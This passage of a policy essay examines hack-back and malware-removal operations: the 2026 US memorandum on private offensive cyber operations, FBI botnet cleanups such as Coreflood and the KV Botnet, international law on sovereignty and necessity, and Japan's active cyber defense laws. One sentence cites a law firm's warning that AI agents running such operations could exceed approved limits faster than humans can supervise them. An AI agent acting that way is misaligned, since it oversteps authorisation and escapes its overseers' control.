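The memorandum's most specific protection applies when a company discovers it has exceeded an operation's approved limits. The company must stop the operation, "conduct minimization procedures" and immediately notify the center, which then notifies the Justice Department. (Minimization usually means limiting what investigators keep and share about people they had no reason to spy on.) The memorandum gives three examples of exceeding the limits: unintentionally targeting a US person, a system in the United States, or a system under a US person's control.

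All three examples are American, but "such as" introduces them, so the list is not exhaustive. If the directors approved an operation against one Dutch server and the company wiped a different one, the company would have to stop and report the mistake, whoever owned the second server.

That doesn't help the dental practice, because its server is the one the directors approved. If the company does exactly what they told it to do, it stays within its limits, even if the practice loses its appointment system for a week. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell the practice, repair the server or pay for the damage.

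| Situation | Hijacked machine in a Texas home | Dutch dental practice's server |
|---|---|---|
| Officials plan an operation against it | Justice Department review and any authorization that US law requires | Justice Department review if international obligations are at stake |
| The company hits it by mistake, outside the approved limits | must stop and report | must stop and report, though no example mentions foreign owners |
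| An approved operation damages it, within the limits | no duty to notify the owner, repair or pay | no duty to notify the owner, repair or pay |

The Texan's advantage comes mainly before the operation. Kikta read this protection as covering only accidental targeting of Americans. That seems too pessimistic, because deliberate activity directed at Americans also requires review and authorization. It is less clear whether the requirement covers an operation against a foreign gang that uses a Texan's router, but searching the router would still raise a constitutional question.

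The Dutch practice has to look elsewhere for protection. The program must respect US obligations under international law, but governments disagree about whether entering a computer abroad without permission violates that law, and the US rejects the view that it always does. A classified annex governs how operations proceed and how officials make sure the operations target only criminal groups. The annex may contain careful rules about hijacked machines, but the practice can't read them, and by its own terms the memorandum gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

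The directors could do more for bystanders than either of these, because they set the limits of each operation. They could tell the company to stop the gang's program, leave patient records alone and keep the website running. But they would have to know that the server belonged to a dental practice, and the memorandum doesn't require them to find out.

### Who pays for the damage

The operating procedures must allow the two departments to demand a bond or escrow of at least $1 million from each company. The departments don't have to demand it, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law and The Record's *Trump taps cyber firms to go on offensive against criminals* both describe it as a requirement. A company forfeits the money if it breaks its contract, but not merely for harming a bystander, and nothing directs the money to an injured owner.

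So a company that follows its instructions may be in much the same position as the immune defender in the earlier calculation, who gains from a strike and pays no compensation for hitting the wrong person. The directors are supposed to weigh that harm instead, but they don't pay for it either.

The practice could try to sue the company, but the law firm Snell & Wilmer lists immunity and indemnification among the questions the memorandum leaves open. If the company were immune, the practice would have to claim against the US government instead. The Federal Tort Claims Act, the main law under which people can sue the government for wrongful damage, excludes claims that arise in a foreign country.

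Insurance may not help the practice much. After Russia's 2017 NotPetya attack on Ukraine did around $10 billion of damage worldwide, the Lloyd's market in London wrote clauses that exclude state-backed cyberattacks from cover. Ivezic points out that an insurer could invoke such a clause if the Dutch government attributed the damage to the United States. The insurer could not do so if an ordinary criminal had wrecked the same server. The wording varies, so the practice might still win, but only after a dispute it might not be able to afford.

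### Companies' doubts and other people's risks

Companies worry more about their own liability. Bailey told the Institute for Security and Technology event that companies would be protected only if they followed the government's directions and used no discretion of their own, and that the government couldn't protect them from foreign law. "They're buying a lot of risk without much protection", he said. They might also lose some powers, because certain laws let service providers protect their own networks only when they aren't acting for the government.

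Employees who carry out these operations risk arrest when they travel abroad. The Record reports that Italian police recently arrested a Chinese citizen on vacation there, and that Italy extradited him to the United States on accusations of working for a company that hacked Americans for the Chinese government. An American engineer who had broken into a Dutch server for the US government might face similar treatment.

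The law firm Steptoe warns that a company that strikes a state-linked gang could face retaliation from the state, which could also harm companies that never joined the programme. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, adds that AI agents running an operation could exceed its approved limits faster than people can supervise them. In October, Bailey (2026) predicted in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* that executives at the largest companies would be reluctant to accept such ill-defined risks. If he is right, smaller companies may run most of the operations, with less money to pay for mistakes.

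Supporters think these problems are manageable. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, argued that letting businesses help deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). CSIS welcomes the extra speed and scale, but wants the government to give companies a list of permitted targets and Congress to give them blanket legal protection for the first year. Such protection would probably attract more companies, but it could also remove an injured owner's best chance of compensation, depending on how Congress wrote it.

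CSIS also suggests starting with a pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. This is a good choice for bystanders because taking money out of a wallet needn't disrupt anyone's router, though a company might still have to search a hijacked machine to find the key. It is also a task where knowing the culprit matters.

Ivezic thinks the program could damage the gentler methods that already work. Foreign hosting companies often remove criminal servers within hours when a researcher asks, because they trust that the researcher isn't working for a government. If they come to suspect that American researchers are working for theirs, they may stop cooperating. The owner of a hijacked server would then be more likely to have it attacked than to get a phone call about it. Ivezic discloses that he advises European and Middle Eastern clients on technology sovereignty, which gives him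 a commercial interest in distrust of American vendors. That interest bears more on his prediction that foreign customers will drop American products than on this argument.

He also raises the case of people forced to commit the crimes. In 2023 the UN's human rights office reported that criminals were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia and making them run online scams. Guards enforce quotas with violence, so cutting a compound's internet connection could get the captives beaten. The captives resemble Nozick's falling man more than the dental practice does, because they take part in the harm without having chosen to. The directors couldn't approve an operation likely to cause serious injuries, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to look into what happens inside a compound after the connection goes down.

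### After the October deadline

The directors had until October 11 to establish the operating procedures, and they can approve only operations that follow those procedures. Nothing requires them to publish the procedures, so the public may not learn whether they met the deadline. On October 15, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still preparing the programme and had not settled how to pay companies or protect them.

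Companies had therefore probably not carried out any operations by then. Later operations could easily stay secret, because nobody has to announce them and surveillance depends on the target not noticing. If an operation broke a bystander's server, the owner might be the first outsider to see the effects, and would probably blame the criminals.

The directors must submit their first status report by February 8, 2027, but only to two executive branch officials. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told The Record that the administration should have worked with Congress on the necessary powers and procedures. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January, so they will be able to hold hearings and demand the procedures and the report. They could also refuse to fund the program, which depends on available appropriations. A law requiring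 companies to notify and compensate bystanders would be harder to pass, since President Trump could veto it.

The outgoing Congress still has to decide on legal protection for the companies that supply the information. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks whether the 2015 information-sharing act would protect a business whose tip led to an operation that damaged the wrong system. The act's liability protections are about to expire, and banks, utilities and other industries want lawmakers to extend them through 2035, according to *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

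## Removing malware from hijacked machines under a court order

Under the August 2026 memorandum, officials must identify a criminal group before they approve an operation. Federal investigators already had a method that starts from the hijacked machines instead. In a *removal operation*, police delete or disable the malware on them, usually under a court order, and most owners find out afterward.

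### Why aim at machines

The argument for this method is that disruption should target the machines an attack runs on, whoever the attacker is. A defender can usually locate those machines long before anyone identifies the attacker, and sometimes the attacker is never identified. In April 2011 the US government sued the operators of Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking passwords. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that the government sued them as 13 "John Does" because it didn't know who they were. Within weeks the botnet had shrunk by nearly 90% in the United States, though in June the FBI still hadn't identified the defendants.

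The attacker also needs the hijacked machines as relays, and removing the malware takes them away, at least for a while. An indictment leaves the relays in place, and a hacker who works for the Chinese government will probably never stand trial in Texas.

Unlike most counter-attacks, removing malware from a hijacked machine usually helps its owner too. When police delete the malware, they stop the threat and leave the owner with a safer machine.

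The culprit still matters, because an operator who stays free can hijack more machines. Officials also had a good idea of who was behind the malware in most of the operations described below. Coreflood is the best evidence that removal can work without identifying the operator.

### From finding a router to telling its owner

The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* describes most of the steps in the operation against the KV Botnet, the network of old routers that Volt Typhoon used. A judge in Houston approved the operation on December 6, 2023.

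Agents first had to find the infected routers. They had tips from companies, reports from victims and data from the botnet. They planned to send one of the botnet's own commands, which makes an infected router report its address and the addresses of the machines that control it. Only an infected router would respond, so a forged or out-of-date address wouldn't mislead the agents.

The agents tested their delete command on every type of Cisco and NetGear router they found in the botnet, and told the judge that it didn't affect any legitimate files. They asked to carry out the operation at any hour within a 14-day period, so that the hackers would have less chance to notice and respond.

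The warrant let the FBI delete the malware, stop the program that gave the hackers an encrypted connection to the router, and block the router from communicating with the rest of the botnet. If any malware survived, agents could restrict it to communicating with itself. They could not copy the owner's files or messages, and they did not ask to install any software. Legally, the FBI was seizing the routers, although they all stayed plugged in where they were.

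The FBI also asked to wait up to 60 days before telling the owners, because hackers who heard of the operation might destroy evidence or change the malware. It would then announce the operation on its website and ask each owner's internet provider to pass on a notice with a copy of the warrant.

### One judge for many districts

Before 2016, the FBI would have found it very hard to get that warrant. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants, generally let magistrate judges authorize searches only in their own districts. The country has 94 districts, and the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) quotes the Justice Department's complaint that getting 94 simultaneous warrants would be impossible in practice. Investigators also had trouble when they didn't know where a computer was. Courthouse News reported that a Texas judge refused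 in 2013 to let the FBI secretly install software on an unknown computer used by unknown suspects.

The 2016 amendment, Rule 41(b)(6)(B), lets one judge authorize remote searches across the country if two conditions hold. The investigation must concern a violation of the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that prohibits damaging computers, and the computers to be searched must have been damaged without authorization and be located in five or more districts. The KV affidavit treats the malware itself as the damage because it impairs the router's integrity. On that reading, almost any botnet with machines in five or more districts qualifies.

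A judge can issue a warrant under the rule without a named suspect. The judge needs probable cause to believe that the property is connected with a crime and is in the place investigators want to search, and the warrant has to describe both the place and the property. The affidavit cites *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), in which the Supreme Court held that police with a warrant may search property even if they don't suspect its owner of a crime.

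This is nearly the reverse of the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have protected victims who entered the attacker's own computer but not a relay. The botnet provision in Rule 41 fits a relay well, but it hardly fits an attacker's own computer, which nobody has damaged. (Investigators can still search that computer with an ordinary warrant if it is in the United States.)

The government had to stop Coreflood without the amendment, so it used a civil lawsuit and a temporary restraining order. The court accepted 13 unnamed defendants.

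### Five operations compared

| Operation | Machines | What officials changed | What they left unrepaired | What owners knew | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood (2011) | hundreds of thousands of PCs; about 19,000 deletion commands | stopped the malware on PCs that checked in; deleted it for some owners | malware on the other PCs | no notice before the stop command; 24 victims agreed in writing to deletion | the 24 reported none |
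| Exchange web shells (2021) | hundreds of servers | copied and deleted the web shells | the flaws that let hackers in; any other malware | public warnings beforehand, individual notice afterward | none known |
| KV Botnet (announced 2024) | hundreds of routers | deleted malware, blocked contact with the botnet | outdated software; any other malware | notice afterward | none, according to the government |
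| PlugX (announced 2025) | about 4,258 computers and networks | made the malware delete itself | infected USB drives | notice afterward | none, according to the government |
| Operation Masquerade (2026) | TP-Link routers in more than 23 states | reset settings, closed the hackers' way in | old routers and outdated software | notice afterward | none, according to the government |

In the Coreflood case, the FBI took over the 29 domain names that the botnet used and pointed them at its own server. Whenever an infected PC checked in for instructions, the server told the malware to stop. The malware started again at every reboot, so the server had to keep sending the command. eWeek's *FBI Claims Victory in Neutralizing Coreflood, But Needs Time for Total Fix* reported that daily check-ins fell from about 800,000 on April 13 to under 100,000 on April 22. A PC checks in each time it starts, so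 one machine could be counted more than once a day. Some of the drop may also be because April 22 was Good Friday, when some offices and schools were closed.

Some of the fall was certainly real. The Justice Department's *Coordinated Law Enforcement Action Leads to Massive Reduction in Size* gives two causes. The malware couldn't update itself while it wasn't running, so antivirus programs caught up with it. Internet providers and the FBI also notified many owners of infections, and those owners cleaned their own machines. The victims included about 20 hospitals or health care companies, three airports and a police department. One hospital network had the malware on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers, and the stop command gave its staff time to repair the damage without also fighting off an ongoing theft.

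The FBI later asked some victims for permission to delete Coreflood entirely, and 24 agreed. In June the FBI asked to close its server because monitoring it took too much work. According to Krebs on Security, the FBI accepted that the malware would start running again on the PCs that still had it, but the criminals no longer had the domains they needed to control it.

The Exchange operation removed *web shells*, small programs that let a hacker run commands on a server from a web browser. A Chinese group had put them on servers running Exchange, Microsoft's email software. The FBI used the web shells' passwords to enter each server, copied the web shell as evidence, and deleted it with a one-line command. FBI (2021), a notice to companies, states that agents didn't patch any flaws or look for anything else the hackers had left.

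French police and the security company Sekoia.io did much of the work in the PlugX operation. According to Courthouse News, Sekoia found the server that controlled the malware in September 2023, and the French police had taken over the hackers' infrastructure by July 2024. PlugX had a built-in command that made it delete its files, stop running and delete itself. The FBI tested this command and used it in the United States under nine successive warrants, the last of which expired in January 2025.

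Operation Masquerade, which the Justice Department announced on April 7, 2026, shows most clearly how removal can help an owner. Russian military hackers had changed the settings of TP-Link routers so that devices behind them looked up domain names on servers the hackers controlled. For selected victims, those servers gave the address of a fake Outlook login page, where the hackers collected passwords and emails. The FBI switched the routers back to their internet providers' name servers and blocked the hackers' way in. The department does not give the number of routers, but iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* puts it in the thousands.

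Police can sometimes disrupt a botnet by entering only a small share of its machines. In 2022 the FBI cut Russian military intelligence off from thousands of devices infected with the Cyclops Blink malware by removing it only from the devices that passed on orders. Those devices belonged to bystanders too. This approach spares most owners an intrusion, but it leaves the malware on their machines.

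### Entry without consent

Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in 2011 that Coreflood was on "other people's computers" (quoted by York University) and that nobody knew what sending commands to them would do. Techdirt's *FBI Hijacks Botnet, With Court Order* (2011) asked whether anyone wanted a precedent for the FBI to send commands to millions of computers.

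Requiring a warrant partly addresses this objection. A judge outside the investigation has to agree that there is probable cause, and the KV warrant listed what agents could do and prohibited nearly everything else. A company that hacks back has no such limits. But the judge hears only from the government. Nobody represents the owners, and probably nobody involved knows how an old router behaves when its settings change.

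Asking owners for consent first is also difficult in practice. The FBI doesn't know who owns most of the machines, and if it tells thousands of strangers about a plan, the hackers may well hear of it too. In the Coreflood operation, the FBI reached a reasonable compromise. It stopped the malware without asking because that was urgent, but it told the owners it could identify how to "opt out" if they wanted to keep Coreflood running. It asked for consent before deleting the malware, since that could wait.

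Late notice is harder to defend. In the PlugX case, the government got its first warrant in August 2024 but delayed public disclosure until January 2025, according to The Record. An owner whose computer the FBI cleaned in August may have gone about five months without learning that Chinese hackers had been able to read their files, and so had no reason to change their passwords or warn anyone whose data was on the computer. The FBI had a reason to keep the operation secret while it was still cleaning other machines, but the secrecy didn't benefit owners whose computers were already clean.

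### Machines that nobody tested

Techdirt also objected that testing a command in a laboratory is very different from sending it to millions of real machines. The criminals had released a new version of Coreflood on the morning the government went to court. The FBI tested its stop command on that version too, but it can't have had long to do so.

The FBI has tested its commands in several ways since then. It tested the web shell commands on its own server and briefed an outside expert on the code. For Snake, a Russian spying program it disabled in 2023, the FBI got physical access to some infected computers with their owners' consent. Real computers are probably a better test than a laboratory copy, because they have years of other software on them.

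The results so far are encouraging. Owners reported no failures after 19,000 commands to delete Coreflood. If the deletion had broken 0.1% of machines, there would have been about 19 failures, and the owners would probably have noticed some of them, since they had agreed to the deletion and knew when to look. But all those machines belonged to 24 victims, so they may have been much alike, and the command could still have failed on an unusual PC elsewhere.

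The other operations are weaker evidence, because the owners didn't know about them at the time. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the PlugX command would have broken about four computers. Their owners would have seen an ordinary computer failure and had no reason to call the FBI. When the government says an operation did no damage, it is relying largely on its own tests.

A command can also cause trouble when it works as planned. In 2024 the FBI cleaned routers that Russian hackers had taken over with malware called Moobot. To keep the hackers out, it changed the routers' firewall rules to block remote management until the owners changed them back. This is sensible for most households, but if an IT company manages a clinic's router from another town, the change presumably locks the company out too, and it might not learn why for weeks.

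Testing a delete command gets harder as botnets grow. The routers in the KV botnet were mostly old models from two manufacturers. The four botnets that authorities disrupted in March 2026 had infected more than three million devices, hundreds of thousands of them in the United States. Nobody could test the command on every model in botnets that large, though the FBI could start with the most common models and leave the rest alone.

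### Reinfection

Removal operations tend to leave the vulnerability that the attacker used unfixed. Exchange servers without Microsoft's patch were still open to anyone who knew about the flaws, and by then several groups did. PlugX spreads on USB drives, according to Nextgov's *FBI deleted Chinese malware from 4,200 US computers* (2025), so an infected drive that was unplugged during the operation could later reinfect a computer.

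The malware on the KV routers existed only in working memory, so an owner could remove it by restarting the router. But a restart also undid the FBI's protective changes, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. An owner who restarted the router after the operation, as people often do when the internet seems slow, would make it vulnerable again. The only lasting solution was to buy a new router.

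The FBI could have made permanent changes or patched the Exchange servers itself, but Welchia's attempts to patch machines had gone wrong. Changing less on a machine reduces the risk of breaking it, but may let someone hijack it again sooner. Masquerade went further than the earlier operations by blocking the hijackers' way in, though owners can undo the changes with the router's reset button.

Removing malware is useful even if the machine is later reinfected. If hackers need a month to take back a router, they can't use it for that month, and they risk exposing their methods when they try. But an operation whose effects last only until the next power cut has to be cheap and very safe to be worth repeating.

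### What Volt Typhoon did next

The KV Botnet's operators tried to rebuild it almost immediately. Lumen's *KV-botnet* reports that they worked for eight hours on December 8, 2023, about ten hours the next day and one hour on December 11. Their server contacted 3,045 devices, including 2,158 NetGear ProSAFE firewalls, about a third of all those visible on the internet. Until then, the botnet had been adding only about 100 devices a month.

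Lumen found that 630 of the 3,045 devices had contact with the operators' server on more than one day, and calls this a reinfection rate of about 21%. That may be too high, because a device could also appear twice if the first attempt to infect it failed. Some of the rebuilding may also not have been a reaction to the FBI, since the operators started using a backup server on December 5, the day before the judge signed the warrant.

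The attempt seems to have failed. Lumen blocked traffic on its own network to the botnet's servers in December and to the backup servers in January, and then saw no new servers that month. In June 2026 Lumen described this part of the botnet, which carried the hackers' traffic, as largely defunct. The FBI's operation, Lumen's blocking and the publicity all helped, but nobody can tell how much each contributed. Lumen also has an interest in saying that its blocking works.

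A sister network called JDY, which the hackers used to scan the internet for vulnerable targets, recovered much better. Lumen suspects that the FBI didn't target it. JDY fell from about 1,500 devices to about 650 in January 2024, apparently because the operators were busy trying to save the other network. By June 2026 it was back above 1,500, mostly in the United States. It once consisted entirely of two Cisco router models but now also includes devices from Ubiquiti, Linksys, Hikvision and others, so a removal operation against it would need much more testing.

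The security company SecurityScorecard gave a more alarming account in November 2024, announcing that Volt Typhoon was back and had compromised 30% of the visible Cisco routers of those two models in 37 days. That figure is weak evidence of rebuilding. The Record's *End-of-life Cisco routers targeted by China’s Volt Typhoon group* had reported in January 2024 that the 37 days ran from December 1, 2023, to January 7, 2024, so they began before the FBI's operation. The figure also counts routers that communicated with suspicious addresses (325 out of 1,116), which doesn't prove they were infected.

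SecurityScorecard has newer, more useful evidence that the group quickly set up new command servers in early 2024. But according to Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024), nobody saw traffic moving across them until September. SecurityScorecard links that traffic to the JDY cluster, which fits Lumen's account. So the hackers kept their ability to build botnets, as critics of removal would expect, but the network the FBI cleaned hadn't recovered two and a half years later.

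The operators worked for the Chinese state from inside China, so arresting them would have been better but wasn't practical. The realistic alternative to cleaning the routers was to leave them infected.

### Asking someone else to act

Police can also ask the owner, the internet provider or the hosting company to deal with a hijacked machine. Police then don't have to enter it without consent, and whoever deals with it often knows more about the machine than the FBI does.

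The Exchange case gives some idea of how well it works to ask owners to remove malware themselves. After Microsoft announced the flaws on March 2, 2021, the company and the government spent the rest of the month publishing warnings, patches and detection tools. Owners removed web shells from thousands of computers, but hundreds of web shells remained at the end of the month. In the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021), an FBI agent predicted that most of the remaining owners wouldn't remove them, because the web shells had unique names that made them hard to find or because the owners lacked the skill. Most owners may well have acted within a month, but those who didn't were the least able to protect themselves.

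People who run email servers are also more likely to read security warnings than people who own a router. The best evidence on households comes from an experiment with 220 customers of an internet provider whose devices had the Mirai malware (Çetin et al., 2019, *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*). Emailing customers made no measurable difference compared with sending nothing. But when the provider cut customers off from most of the internet and showed them a page explaining the problem, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. Many infections disappeared even among customers who weren't notified, probably because Mirai, like the KV malware, doesn't survive a restart.

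That result suggests that the notices sent after a removal operation may not work well, since the FBI usually asks providers to pass on a message rather than disconnect anyone. The KV owners needed to buy new routers, which is a lot to ask of someone whose internet is working and who has just received a strange message about the FBI.

The Coreflood operation had better results, and about 25 of the largest American internet providers helped notify customers. But many of the victims the FBI could identify were companies, universities and hospitals with their own technical staff. The effect of the notices also can't be separated from that of the antivirus programs. And the botnet's decline leveled off with some PCs still infected.

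Providers can act faster than owners because they can block traffic themselves. Lumen blocked three of the KV Botnet's servers on December 12, 2023, the day after the operators' last burst of activity. Lumen took longer to block the backup servers, which had been running for nearly five weeks by then. Blocking a command server doesn't change anything on a bystander's router, and Lumen didn't need a warrant to do it on its own network. But traffic on other companies' networks still gets through, and the operators can move to a new server.

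Hosting companies can shut down a rented command server. Ivezic claims that foreign hosts often do so within hours, but this is based on experience rather than a count, and it applies only to hosts that cooperate. Such shutdowns also don't help with a router in somebody's house.

Asking owners to remove malware themselves can disrupt them more than deleting it remotely. The provider in the Mirai experiment achieved its 92% cleanup rate by cutting off most of each infected customer's internet access, while most owners of KV routers probably never noticed that the FBI had deleted the malware. A clinic that depends on its connection might well prefer the FBI's delete command, if someone has tested it on that model of router.

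## Hijacked machines in another country

One American judge can let the FBI clean routers in dozens of US districts, but most hijacked machines are abroad. When a government enters a machine abroad, both the owner and the country where the machine is located may object, because a state generally may not exercise power on another state's territory without its consent. The rule applies only to states, so a company that hacks back on its own doesn't break it, though it probably breaks the other country's computer-crime law. If the company works under a government's direction, as in the program of August 2026, international law usually treats its acts as the government's.

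### Whether entry breaches sovereignty

Japanese police may not fly to Lisbon and carry off a server, because that would violate Portugal's sovereignty, its authority over its own territory. Governments disagree about whether the police would also violate it by reaching the same server over the internet.

Britain has taken the most permissive position. In a 2018 speech, Jeremy Wright, then the attorney general, said that international law contains no specific rule against violating territorial sovereignty by cyber means. On this view, an operation is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, such as the bans on using force and on coercing another state in its own affairs. Deleting malware from a dentist's router does neither, so Britain would presumably consider it lawful.

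France and the African Union are much stricter. In a 2019 paper, the French defense ministry treats any cyberattack by a state on French systems, and any effect a state produces on French territory by digital means, as a breach of sovereignty. In 2024 the African Union, which has 55 member states, declared that unauthorized access by a state is unlawful even if it does no harm.

Germany and Canada accept that sovereignty is a binding rule but don't think negligible effects violate it. The US takes the vaguer position that entering a computer abroad can violate sovereignty but doesn't always. Japan accepts that cyber operations can violate sovereignty, and gives the example of disabling critical infrastructure, including medical institutions (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Basic Position of the Government of Japan on International Law Applicable*, 2021).

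If a government sends the same delete command to routers in several countries, it may be acting lawfully by British standards and unlawfully by African ones. By German standards, the answer may depend on whether the routers still work afterward. A command that breaks one machine in a thousand could then breach the sovereignty of the country where that machine is. The 2017 edition of the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed that sovereignty is a rule but disagreed on whether an operation that leaves a machine working can break it.

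Police have an additional problem because international law has traditionally been strict about keeping law enforcement within a state's own borders, and deleting malware under a court order looks like law enforcement. A government that tolerates foreign spies reading a server might still object to foreign police openly changing it.

It is also unclear which countries along an attack's path the defender must ask for permission. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper by Yurcik and Doss, lists among the problems of military hack-backs the need for clearance from every country whose routers lie between the two sides. That seems excessive for routers that only forward packets, as they do for everyone. Asking permission makes more sense for a relay that the defender has to break into, so an attack through relays in three countries could require permission from three governments.

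Kurosaki, a professor at Japan's National Defense Academy, concludes in *The International Legal Framework for Japan's Active Cyber Defense* (2023) that it is hard to predict when such operations break the rules, partly because other countries' views differ. A cautious government therefore needs a justification that holds even if the other country is right about sovereignty. Kurosaki discusses two, countermeasures and necessity.

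### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily.

Under Article 49, a state may aim countermeasures only at the state responsible for the original wrong. The victim must therefore attribute the attack to a state, which usually rules out countermeasures in response to attacks by criminals. According to CCDCOE's *National position of Japan (2021)*, Japan holds that a private hacker's acts don't in principle count as a state's unless the hacker was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A government that merely ignores a ransomware gang in its territory hasn't necessarily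 instructed, directed or controlled it.

Even perfect attribution may not justify hacking a hijacked machine in another country. Suppose Japan can prove that the Chinese military is attacking a Japanese port through a hijacked router in the Netherlands. International law then allows Japan to break some of its obligations to China as a countermeasure, which needn't involve computers. But entering the router would infringe the rights of the Netherlands, which has done nothing wrong. The law on countermeasures would help justify hacking back only if Japan struck a machine in China, and attackers use relays like the router to keep Japan from finding that machine.

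The duty of due diligence offers one way around this. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national positions, Japan thinks this duty applies to cyber operations. If the Dutch government knew about the router and did nothing, it would be committing a wrong of its own, and Japan could take countermeasures against it without knowing who the hackers were.

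Not every country accepts that the duty is binding in cyberspace. The duty also depends on what the government knew, and few governments know which of their citizens' routers have malware. The victim would normally have to report the router and give the Dutch government time to act. Most friendly governments would presumably act on the report, so this argument is mainly useful against governments that ignore repeated requests.

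### Necessity

A state can invoke necessity even when nobody has done anything wrong. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and began leaking oil. After other attempts to contain the spill failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. Liberia hadn't attacked Britain, and Britain didn't need to establish who was at fault for the accident before dealing with the oil. The International Law Commission later used the case to illustrate necessity.

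Article 25 sets the conditions. The act must be the only way for a state to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril". It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state whose rights it infringes, or of the international community. A state that contributed to the danger can't use the plea, though small contributions don't count. (A country that left its power grid unpatched for years might have some explaining to do.)

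| | Countermeasures | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rights the action may infringe | only those of the state responsible for the wrong | those of an innocent state too |
| What the victim has to establish | which state is responsible | how serious and how close the danger is |
| How serious the situation must be | any breach of international law, with a proportionate response | grave and imminent peril to an essential interest |
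| What the victim must try first | asking the other state to stop, unless the matter is urgent | every other lawful way of averting the danger |

Necessity fits hijacked machines better, because a state can plead it without attributing the attack to another state, and the country where the machine is located is usually as innocent as the machine's owner. Under the Tallinn Manual, a state may plead necessity even when the attackers are private criminals or unknown. Japan's government also accepts the plea if the conditions of Article 25 are met, according to the Cyber Policy Portal.

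But the conditions exclude most crime. A gang that steals an engineering firm's designs seriously harms the firm but doesn't put any essential interest of the country at risk. Consumer fraud costs Americans billions of dollars a year, but it consists of many separate thefts, and seizing one command server would prevent few of them. An attack on a national government comes closer to meeting the conditions. Costa Rica's president declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware crippled the finance ministry and other agencies. Even then, damage already done wouldn't count, so entering the gang's server would have had to avert some danger still to come.

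The requirement that there be no other way may exclude even more cases, and courts enforce it. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that environmental dangers had made it necessary to abandon a dam project on the Danube, because the dangers were too uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

### Japan's active cyber defense laws

Japan passed laws in May 2025 that let its police and Self-Defense Forces enter and disable servers used in cyberattacks. The laws left the ban on unauthorized computer access unchanged, so a company that hacks back is still breaking the law. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture* describes the targets as foreign servers identified as staging grounds for attacks. That definition depends on what a server is doing, so officials don't have to name the attacker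 first.

The Japanese blogger Jxck (2026) explains in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか* that the police normally act, even when the server is abroad. The Self-Defense Forces join them, on the prime minister's order, against sophisticated attacks backed by a foreign government. Their power to act belongs to the same legal category as taking a knife from someone waving it around, or entering a house because somebody inside is screaming. Police don't need a warrant and don't have to warn the owner. Specially trained officers do need approval from a supervisory commission, though in an emergency they can notify it afterward.

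For a server abroad, the law also requires the police or the defense ministry to consult the foreign minister first. That should bring in someone who knows the other country's position on sovereignty, but it doesn't give that country a say. The domestic threshold for acting is lower than Article 25's, since police may act to prevent serious harm to property. An operation could therefore meet the domestic threshold and still fail Article 25's test of necessity, in which case Japan would have to argue that it hadn't violated any country's sovereignty.

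These powers took effect on October 1, 2026. In テレ朝NEWS's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026), a television report from that day, a senior government figure compares them to the ability to strike an enemy's bases. The comparison is unfortunate because the target may be a florist's hijacked web server in a friendly country. Japan Press Weekly's *Gov't strategy will allow for constant surveillance of general public* (2025) objects that neutralizing a server abroad could count as a preemptive act of war. Few governments would call deleting one malicious program a use of force, but the worry would be fair if the operation shut down a power station.

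The part of the law that would help police find the servers isn't in force yet. According to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), the government can't start collecting and acting on communications data under the new rules until November 23, 2027. Jxck adds that the rules cover only traffic that crosses Japan's borders or passes between other countries, and only data such as IP addresses. If an attack on a Tokyo company runs through a hijacked router in Tokyo, the rules may not cover that last step, though officials could still see the foreign traffic that controls the router. Some members of the ruling parties want to cover domestic traffic too.

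Within weeks, hackers broke into a GMO Internet Group service that rents servers to currency traders. As many as 26,739 servers may have been affected, according to *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack* (Stan, 2026). The hackers threatened to make unauthorized trades through accounts at more than 70 brokers. GMO refused to pay and on October 24 asked the government to neutralize the attackers' infrastructure, which it said would be the first use of the new powers. Two days later, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Takaichi Orders Cybersecurity Measures as Attacks Grow* (2026), Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised countermeasures, including steps to "access and neutralize the threat", but gave no details.

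By October 28 a website that was leaking a GMO customer's data had gone down. *Japan's GMO Internet Confirms Attacker Site Taken Down* (2026) mentions only GMO's work with other companies. The police may also have acted, but Jxck notes that the government doesn't publish these operations, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has used the powers yet.

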